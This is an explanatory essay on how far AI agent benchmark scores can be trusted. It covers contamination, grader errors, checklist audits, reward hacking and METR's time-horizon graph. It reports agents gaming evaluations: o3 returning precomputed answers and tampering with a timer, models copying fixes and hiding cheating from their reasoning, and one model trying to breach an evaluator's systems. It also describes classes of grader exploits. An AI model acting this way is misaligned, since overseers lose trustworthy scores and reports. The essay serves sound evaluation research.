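OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed to resist contamination. It has 1,865 problems in three parts: a public set, a held-out set, and a commercial set from 18 private codebases obtained through partnerships with startups. The 731 problems in the public set use code under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone distributing software based on the code to share their own code. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, expected these licences to keep the code out of companies' training data.

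A licence may deter a company from using code, but it does not hide the code. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it acknowledged in a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens both benchmarks for memorised problems and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores.

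The top score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers put the share at 34.1%, and AI agents under human supervision put it at 27.4%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test less than five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

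If 30% of the tasks were broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. To pass any of the others, the agent must have guessed, remembered or found the hidden requirement.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) released a repaired public set. It fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, although many of the fixes changed grading files rather than the task itself. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Whenever they corrected an instruction in response to a reported fault, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

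On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. The repair made the benchmark fairer but left it almost useless for ranking the best agents. A harder subset of 51 tasks separates weaker systems but not the top four. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes predate the models, so they cannot rule out memorisation.

### The price of secrecy and fresh tasks

A secret test set stops developers from writing policies for known tasks, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in it. OpenAI and Dan and colleagues could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public set because they could read it. The other 1,134 problems came from the same process and may well have similar faults, but outside researchers cannot count them.

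A developer can overfit even to secret tasks by submitting many versions of an agent and keeping whichever scores highest. Bjarnason and colleagues found a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 2.8 points above their average by chance. To prevent this, the organisers would have to limit submissions as well as hide the tasks.

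Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that private ones were about as likely as public ones to be saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. They advise against relying on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which weakens the finding. Saturation can also occur without overfitting, because models that have mastered a task should all score near the top, even on a secret test.

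Another remedy is to keep collecting new tasks that models cannot have trained on. This requires knowing when each model's training data ends, and *Longtail-SWE* (2026) notes that companies often do not disclose the date. New tasks also make it harder to track progress. If a model scores lower on this month's set than on last year's, it may have memorised the old tasks, or the new ones may be harder.

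Old tasks also need maintenance, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each kind. Freezing the test environment makes results reproducible but the test less realistic. Removing doubtful tasks leaves a cleaner test that covers less. Adding new tasks doesn't fix old ones that break after release, for example because a website has changed.

Companies increasingly report scores on their own private tests. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal OpenAI coding benchmark, against 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI published no results for rival models and no description of the tasks. This is the reverse of a proper holdout, because the tasks are hidden from everyone except the company with the strongest reason to tune its agent to them. It would be better for an independent evaluator to run the secret tests, though readers would have to trust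 the evaluator's work, and testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the tasks to the developer.

Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including scores on internal tests, come with an audit trail. The trail would include the reviewers' findings, the tests' hidden requirements, the evaluator's checks for leaks, and the score on any cleaner subset. An evaluator could publish much of this without revealing the tasks. OpenAI did not release its task-by-task verdicts from either audit, so other researchers could not recalculate old scores from them on the sound tasks alone.

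## Do the scores measure what they claim to measure?

A faulty test can produce a misleading score even when the tasks are new to the agent and its developer reports the full cost and setup. Evaluators check for three kinds of fault.

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, depends on the computer's battery level, but the virtual machine supplies no battery data, so even a perfect agent fails.

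Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. One agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the language model grader marked it correct.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the general ability it is said to measure. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A model that passes the exam may still be a poor lawyer, even if the questions and marking are sound.

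### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from 78 benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used in model announcements between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They narrowed the 25 that tested agents to 17, then chose ten that were popular, open source and varied in the abilities they tested. They gave each benchmark one point or zero on every applicable item. The items cover, for example, whether the agent can reach the answers, whether anyone confirmed that the tasks can be solved, and whether the grader accepts different wordings of a right answer.

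Seven of the ten benchmarks had task faults, seven had outcome faults, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The two counts of seven sound worse than they are, because they match the published scores only if missing a single item counts as a fault. MLE-bench counts as having task faults because its prompt does not give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-bench Verified counts as having outcome faults because its developers did not use an objective measure of how thorough the tests are, though neither omission shows that any score is wrong.

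The reporting gaps are more worrying. Nine of the ten benchmarks came without a measure of statistical significance, and nine came without a score for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

That check would have exposed a flaw in TAU-bench. Some of its customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses. The grader checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. An agent that does nothing passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline ones, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

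Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, which is not quite right. An agent that reads the rules and refuses deserves to pass those tasks. An agent with no ability can score 38%, but the overestimate for a real agent could be anywhere from zero to 38 points. The case also shows how blurry the categories are. The paper's text presents it as a failure of task validity, but in its tables TAU-bench passes every task validity check and loses its points on outcome validity.

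KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The grader runs each kernel on random numbers and compares the results with a reference, but it never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Random numbers can also miss errors. If a function returns zero for every input below 2, and the grader tries only such inputs, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini write extra tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on kernels from an earlier project. They concluded that the original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), one of Zhu's coauthors, instead gives 31% as the share of passing kernels that were wrong, which agrees with the first figure only if every kernel had passed.

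WebArena's loose text matching and unreliable model grader inflated scores by a smaller amount, 1.4% to 5.2%. The paper's introduction gives only the upper figure.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause, so the attacker can learn about its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for a pause command, but a command can appear in the log without running. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 points, which seems to be the source of the 33% reduction in overestimation reported in the paper's abstract. Closing a separate shortcut lowered success rates by another 10%. Zhu had also led the work on CVE-Bench, so the team knew the benchmark unusually well, and outsiders using the same checklist might find fewer problems.

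### What grader errors do to a score

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that truly succeeds on 30% of tasks would get a reported score of 42.5%, with 28.5 points from correct results and 14 from wrong ones. An agent that truly succeeds on 60% of tasks would score 65%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

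In general, if a grader accepts a share *a* of correct results and a share *b* of wrong ones:

reported score = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × true score

In the example, *b* is 0.20 and *a* − *b* is 0.75. An agent with no ability therefore scores 20%, and the measured gap between any two agents is a quarter smaller than the true gap. Scores are too high when the true success rate is below 80%. Above that rate, more good work is rejected than bad work is accepted, so scores are too low, and an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 87.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship for language models that act as graders.

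Evaluators who know the two error rates can correct the reported score by subtracting *b* and dividing by *a* − *b*, which turns 65% back into 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate the rates from a sample of results with known answers and how to put a confidence interval on the corrected score. Dividing by 0.75 makes the random error in the score a third larger, and the estimated error rates add further uncertainty. When a grader is barely better than chance, *a* − *b* is close to zero and the correction becomes useless.

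*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere. Caban also cites a study that compared automatic graders with people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at 0.835. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single language model, 0.432 for a panel of three models, and 0.049 for a program that searched for the expected text.

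A grader can also miss most of an agent's failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of a transaction agent in commercial use and recognised about a fifth of the types of failure. A reported failure rate of 0% from such a grader is almost no evidence that the agent works.

### When graders fail good work

Benchmark graders also reject good work, although critics mostly talk about inflated scores. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

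| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop use) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (research on the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In total, 15.3% of the recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) should not have been counted against the agent. Grader errors accounted for 10.7% of recorded failures and broken tasks for 4.7%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find, but the grader rejected the list. In an AssistantBench run, the agent did not complete the task, but it had no fair chance to because the search engine returned an error and the agent then met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to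 keep out automated visitors.

The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four had judged, one language model called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people called 20.2% wrong. The sample for each benchmark is also small, so the zero for WorkArena does not prove that its grader is reliable.

Successes wrongly marked as failures affect low scores more than high ones. If 10.7% of an agent's reported failures were really successes, a reported score of 40% should be about 46%, and a reported score of 90% should be about 91%. This assumes that all the passes were right. Dong and colleagues did not check any passes, so their audit cannot show whether the five benchmarks understate or overstate ability overall.

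Tests can also become less accurate over time. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and they estimated that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. The 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, so 28 points is the most the agent could have lost, and only if it would have solved all of them had they worked.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents' passes on two benchmarks could be trusted. They trusted a pass only if the grader gave the same verdict when rerun, the answer came from work they could trace, the agent's final report was not seriously false, and repeated runs gave similar scores. Only 22.6% of 84 passes met all four conditions on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and 42.2% of 180 did on Terminal-Bench, which tests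 work at the command line. The other passes could still be genuine, because an agent that solves a task properly three times in five fails the condition on repeated runs, and a pass also counts as untrusted if the researchers could not rerun the grader.

### From isolated tasks to a job

Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a benchmark of bug fixes measures only how well agents fix similar bugs. Concluding that an agent could do a programmer's job also requires knowing how much of the job consists of such tasks and whether the agent could still do them under real working conditions.

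Agent benchmarks cover real-world work poorly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and law for 0.3%, even though the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. They suspect that developers choose fields where tasks are easy to state and answers are easy to check. If so, the benchmarks leave out work where a good result is hard to define, and success on easily checked tasks may not carry over to it.

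A benchmark task usually comes with the documents the agent needs, while an employee has to find them. *WorkWorlds* (2026) kept the tasks and documents the same but made agents search for the evidence in a simulated company. In three tasks, this changed which agent scored highest. Extra documents did no harm as long as the agent found the right ones, so searching seems to be a separate ability that tests don't measure when they supply the documents.

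Jobs also combine tasks. As with STeP's fixed policies, small chances of failure at each step add up over a long job unless the agent catches and repairs its mistakes. Testing each step separately cannot show whether the agent does this.

People accept exams as evidence about human applicants because someone who can pass the bar exam usually has the other abilities a lawyer needs. An AI system might pass without having those abilities, so inferring them from its score requires further evidence, such as a comparison between benchmark scores and results at work. Low scores are easier to interpret, because an agent that fails at routine parts of a job in a fair test with a good scaffold is unlikely to manage the whole job.

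Safety evaluators face the same question when they use tasks to judge how dangerous a system is. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, and concludes that public benchmarks do not cover these abilities at all. That conclusion is too strong, because MLE-bench is public and bears on autonomous AI development. But MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and a high score in those is only indirect evidence that a system could run a research programme by itself.

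### Do the errors compound?

In TAU-bench, a language model plays the customer, which adds another source of error because real customers may behave differently. Caban reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

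Caban argues that errors in tasks, simulated users and graders compound. Caban gives each of these three stages a validity between 0 and 1 and caps the validity of the whole test at their product. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains.

This is a useful warning but a weak measurement. Caban calls it a conceptual bound rather than a theorem, and does not compute the total for any real benchmark because the figure for the grader is always missing. Some of the other figures are doubtful. For TAU-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses the airline tasks' figure of 38% instead of the retail figure of 6%. Caban gives SWE-bench a task validity of 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the rankings on a leaderboard. That share depends on how closely the scores are bunched, and the same tests lowered scores by only about 2%. The 41% may also belong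 to a different version of the benchmark, since Zhu and colleagues give 24% for SWE-bench Verified in their main text and 40.9% in an appendix.

Errors in tasks and graders compound when they shrink the measured gap between agents, but they can offset each other in a single agent's score. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, and the grader accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work. An agent that can do half of the possible tasks completes 45% of the full set. The grader also passes a tenth of the remaining 55%, so the reported score is 50.5%, close to the agent's true 50% on possible tasks. Two agents that can do 30% and 70% of the possible tasks would score 34.3% and 66.7%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32.4, because each type of error reduces it by a tenth (40 × 0.9 × 0.9).

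### When a flawed benchmark can still rank agents

Caban accepts that flawed tests give a "directional signal", and defenders of benchmarks can make a stronger claim. If every agent faces the same tasks and the same grader error rates, and the grader accepts correct work more often than wrong work, a better agent will score higher on average. The grader in the earlier example inflated both scores but still ranked the agents correctly.

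Grading errors can shrink the measured gap between two agents, so the true gap has to be large enough to remain detectable despite the noise. If a grader shrinks differences to 75% of their true size, an evaluator needs roughly 1.8 times as many tasks to detect them as reliably. Zhu and colleagues give the example of BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, where a check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. Allowing for such errors, they calculated that the top entry, which scored 74.9%, could have a true rank anywhere from 1st to 13th, while GPT-4, in 52nd place with 46.4%, could rank only from 50th to 53rd. Their method makes the questionable assumption that a recorded pass is as likely to be wrong as a recorded failure, but it makes sense that errors could change the exact order at the top without changing the broad order.

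The grader's error rates also have to be about the same for every agent, which is harder to guarantee. Suppose agent A actually completes 50% of tasks and agent B 45%, and the grader accepts 95% of correct work from both. B's mistakes look more convincing, so the grader accepts 25% of them but only 10% of A's. A then scores 52.5%, while B, the worse agent, scores 56.5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a model grader's accuracy on exam questions can depend on whose answers it marks. Accuracy can be summarised by *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it marked those from Gemma 3. Fiedler also shows that correcting for grader error can make a comparison less accurate. In one subject, applying the same error rates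 to both models made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader separately on each agent they compare.

Trends over time are also reliable only if the scores measure what they claim to measure. Early agents often fail in obvious ways. If later agents produce wrong work that looks right, a grader may accept more of it and exaggerate the progress. Broken tasks understate progress because they hold scores down as a benchmark ages. Repairing those tasks can also interrupt the trend. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a later version of TAU-bench corrected dozens of invalid tasks, so old and new scores are comparable only if someone reruns the old agents on the corrected version. Shortcuts are a further risk, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a test with shortcuts is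 not valid merely because current agents decline to use them.

A correct ranking is enough to choose between two products, but not to tell whether an agent has crossed a threshold. With the grader that accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, an agent that actually succeeds on 40% of tasks scores 50%. If a company's safety policy required new safeguards at 50%, that agent would trigger them ten points too early.

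## Can agents score well by gaming the test?

A flawed grader accepts some wrong work by accident. An agent can raise its score much further if it works out what the grader accepts and produces that instead of doing the task. Getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for high scores, including those it gets through loopholes. Agents receive no reward during an evaluation, but they can carry over habits from training.

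Critics claim that benchmarks have loopholes that allow reward hacking, and that real agents use them. A researcher can show that a loophole exists by building something that exploits it, but showing that real agents use it requires examining the records of their runs.

### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. The team built an agent to exploit the grading. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

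*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, automates the search for exploits. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find where the grader relies on something the agent can influence, and build a working exploit. Each exploit could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and MLE-bench. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all. OSWorld was among the nine, although the first audit had reached only 73% on it a month earlier, which suggests that when an auditor fails to break a benchmark, the search may have been too weak.

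Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight kinds. In some benchmarks the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the grading. Others leave the answers within the agent's reach or give it permissions it doesn't need. Some graders run files the agent supplied, or accept test results the agent could have altered. Others have gaps in their scoring rules, match text too loosely, or rely on a language model that can be swayed by how an answer is worded. Most flaws affected a single task or the entire benchmark. A few of the benchmark-wide flaws accounted for the near-perfect scores, so the total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how bad the problem is.

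Wang and colleagues also had a second agent patch the benchmarks. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Those four were better designed, and after three rounds of patching, the share was below 10% on each. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack no longer found any hackable tasks, though some may remain. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit, and Wang and colleagues think that benchmarks with such basic design faults need rebuilding.

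None of this proves that any published score is false. BenchJack had instructions to look for exploits and had read the grading code beforehand. An agent asked only to fix a bug may never notice the loophole.

### What agents do when they can cheat

Some agents do find ways to game the test. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's version history.

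The best-known early measurements are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, it found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%), including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, it found 8 cases in 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the scoring code, the tasks were harder, and the scaffold was different. The BenchJack paper cites METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hack in more than 30% of runs, but that figure applies only to o3 on RE-Bench.

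In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It submitted one that found and returned the answer the grader had already computed, and that also interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. Even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do well on its tasks, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

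The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, searched its old logs in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench. In the CVE-Bench cases, the agent was supposed to use a particular weakness to affect a server, but it got the same effect another way, for example by flooding the server until it stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, they found two kinds of cheating, in 0.1% and 0.2% of runs.

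Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none had ever guessed right.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted how often AI models tried to cheat on its hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls these figures lower bounds, because the language model that searched the logs may have missed cases. The institute also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results.

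In one of these tests, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The institute says the attempt could have worked against weaker defences.

### Why the rates disagree

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 with 25 reward-hacking scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

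The Center for AI Safety had published much worse figures in September. Its benchmark, *CheatBench* (2026), plants opportunities to cheat in ten categories of task, including mathematics, coding and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, while the next-best model had a rate of 39% and Grok had a rate of 78%.

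The same model, Opus 5.5, therefore cheated 4.1% of the time in one set of tests and 11% in the other. Both figures could be right, because a cheating rate depends on how tempting the opportunities are and on what the researchers count. *CheatBench* counts a software engineering task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, which raises the rate. It also counts sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which many people would not call cheating.

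Even on a single benchmark, the cheating rate depends partly on whether failed runs are included in the total. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes a study by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. This is about ten times CAISI's figure, but CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, and the two studies covered different sets of runs.

Researchers also disagree about whether better models cheat more. The UK institute found no clear link with capability and concluded that training has a large influence, though it compared only five models from two companies. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Current models differ widely on Gray Swan's tests,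 which fits the view that a developer's training choices matter but does not rule out an effect of capability.

These figures show that agents from several developers exploit loopholes without anyone telling them to. The frequency varies too much for any single rate to correct a published score, so an evaluator has to check the runs behind that score.

### If no agent takes the shortcut

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026) separates three steps: the test exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads. It argues that a test's validity cannot depend on agents never exploiting the shortcut, so logs showing that no agent used a loophole do not justify leaving it open.

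An audit of AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, found that 24 of the tasks had a shortcut. In 19 of those, the shortcut came from a flaw in the grading procedure or from hidden information that the agent could reach. One task asked the agent to search for the most efficient way to sort 16 inputs, but the agent submitted a solution that was already public and got full credit. In a database task, the agent could have used files containing the expected results, but it wrote a genuine program anyway.

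The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, which combines the first two steps. Two-thirds of the tasks had a shortcut, but several agents solved such tasks properly, so the share in which an agent cheated must be lower.

The argument is convincing as a rule for designing benchmarks. If a new agent takes a shortcut that older ones missed or declined, its score will rise even if it is no better at the intended task. An open loophole also penalises agents that follow the instructions, as NIST points out. But some scores from a test with a loophole are still valid, such as the pass given to the agent that wrote a genuine database program.

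Relying on the logs is risky, however, because detectors miss some copying. The audit used a language model to judge whether agents had copied solutions on Frontier Science, a set of research questions based on published papers. In a sample checked by hand, the model flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer.

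Closing the loophole is safer, but it can make the test less realistic. CAISI had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install the software their tasks required, and o3 used that access to look up how the project had fixed the bug. Programmers need the internet too, but the fix for the bug they are working on normally doesn't exist yet.

### Bad measurement, useful warning

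Reward hacking can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. When it counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

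The low figure may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it tried. The high figure counts tasks as solved even though the agent cheated on them. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but because of the cheating, it had to base that judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

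The same runs are also evidence about alignment. Older game-playing programs that exploited bugs could not know what their designers wanted. But o3 cheats and then, when asked, says that its plan goes against the user's intention, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its cheating. METR learned this from tests it had designed to measure ability, so critics are wrong to say that agent evaluations reveal nothing about alignment.

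A milder version of the charge still holds, because scores alone don't show whether a model is aligned. A successful cheat and an honest solution both count as a pass until someone reads the transcript, and even reading it does not always settle the question. CAISI's definition of cheating deliberately ignores what the model understood, which is right for judging a measurement but not for judging the model. An agent that looks up a published answer may be doing what a sensible researcher would. METR acknowledges that a model in a hacking test may think unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

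Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether it cheated. In the UK institute's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no help, although in 2025 METR had found o3 quite open about its methods. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of them in 40% of cases.

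High rates of cheating are therefore better evidence than low ones. A model that cheats in half its runs has a problem that its developer needs to fix, whatever the model's motives. A low rate could mean that the developer has fixed the problem, that the test left out the situations in which the model would cheat, or that the model has learned to cheat less visibly. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor, and recommends instead using the monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and so might catch something worse. By the same reasoning, METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. A developer that had solved the problem would face the same suspicion, and would need evidence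 from inside the model or its training to dispel it.

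## How far can the time-horizon graph be trusted?

The best-known graph in AI shows time horizons, which METR could not measure precisely for GPT-5.6 Sol. It plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic vertical scale, so a horizon that doubles at a steady pace appears as a straight line. In April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the graph for signs that the boom was speeding up or slowing down. The graph was also the main input to the timelines forecast of AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such forecasts have spread confidence that the evidence does not justify.

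### From human hours to a trend line

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

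Each agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The formula in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices is equivalent to this one, where *t* is the time a person needs for the task:

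P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the agent's actual results most likely, and it reduces the weight of tasks that come from a large family of similar ones. Setting the chance of success to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

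*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 4 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 0.4 hours (24 minutes). The curve also predicts that it would solve 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. A real model, Opus 4.5, came close to this example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.58.

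An agent with a four-hour time horizon is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

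The last step is to draw a line through the horizons of successive leading models. METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a 3.3-fold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, reports that METR had already noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points to support it.

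### Whose hours are they?

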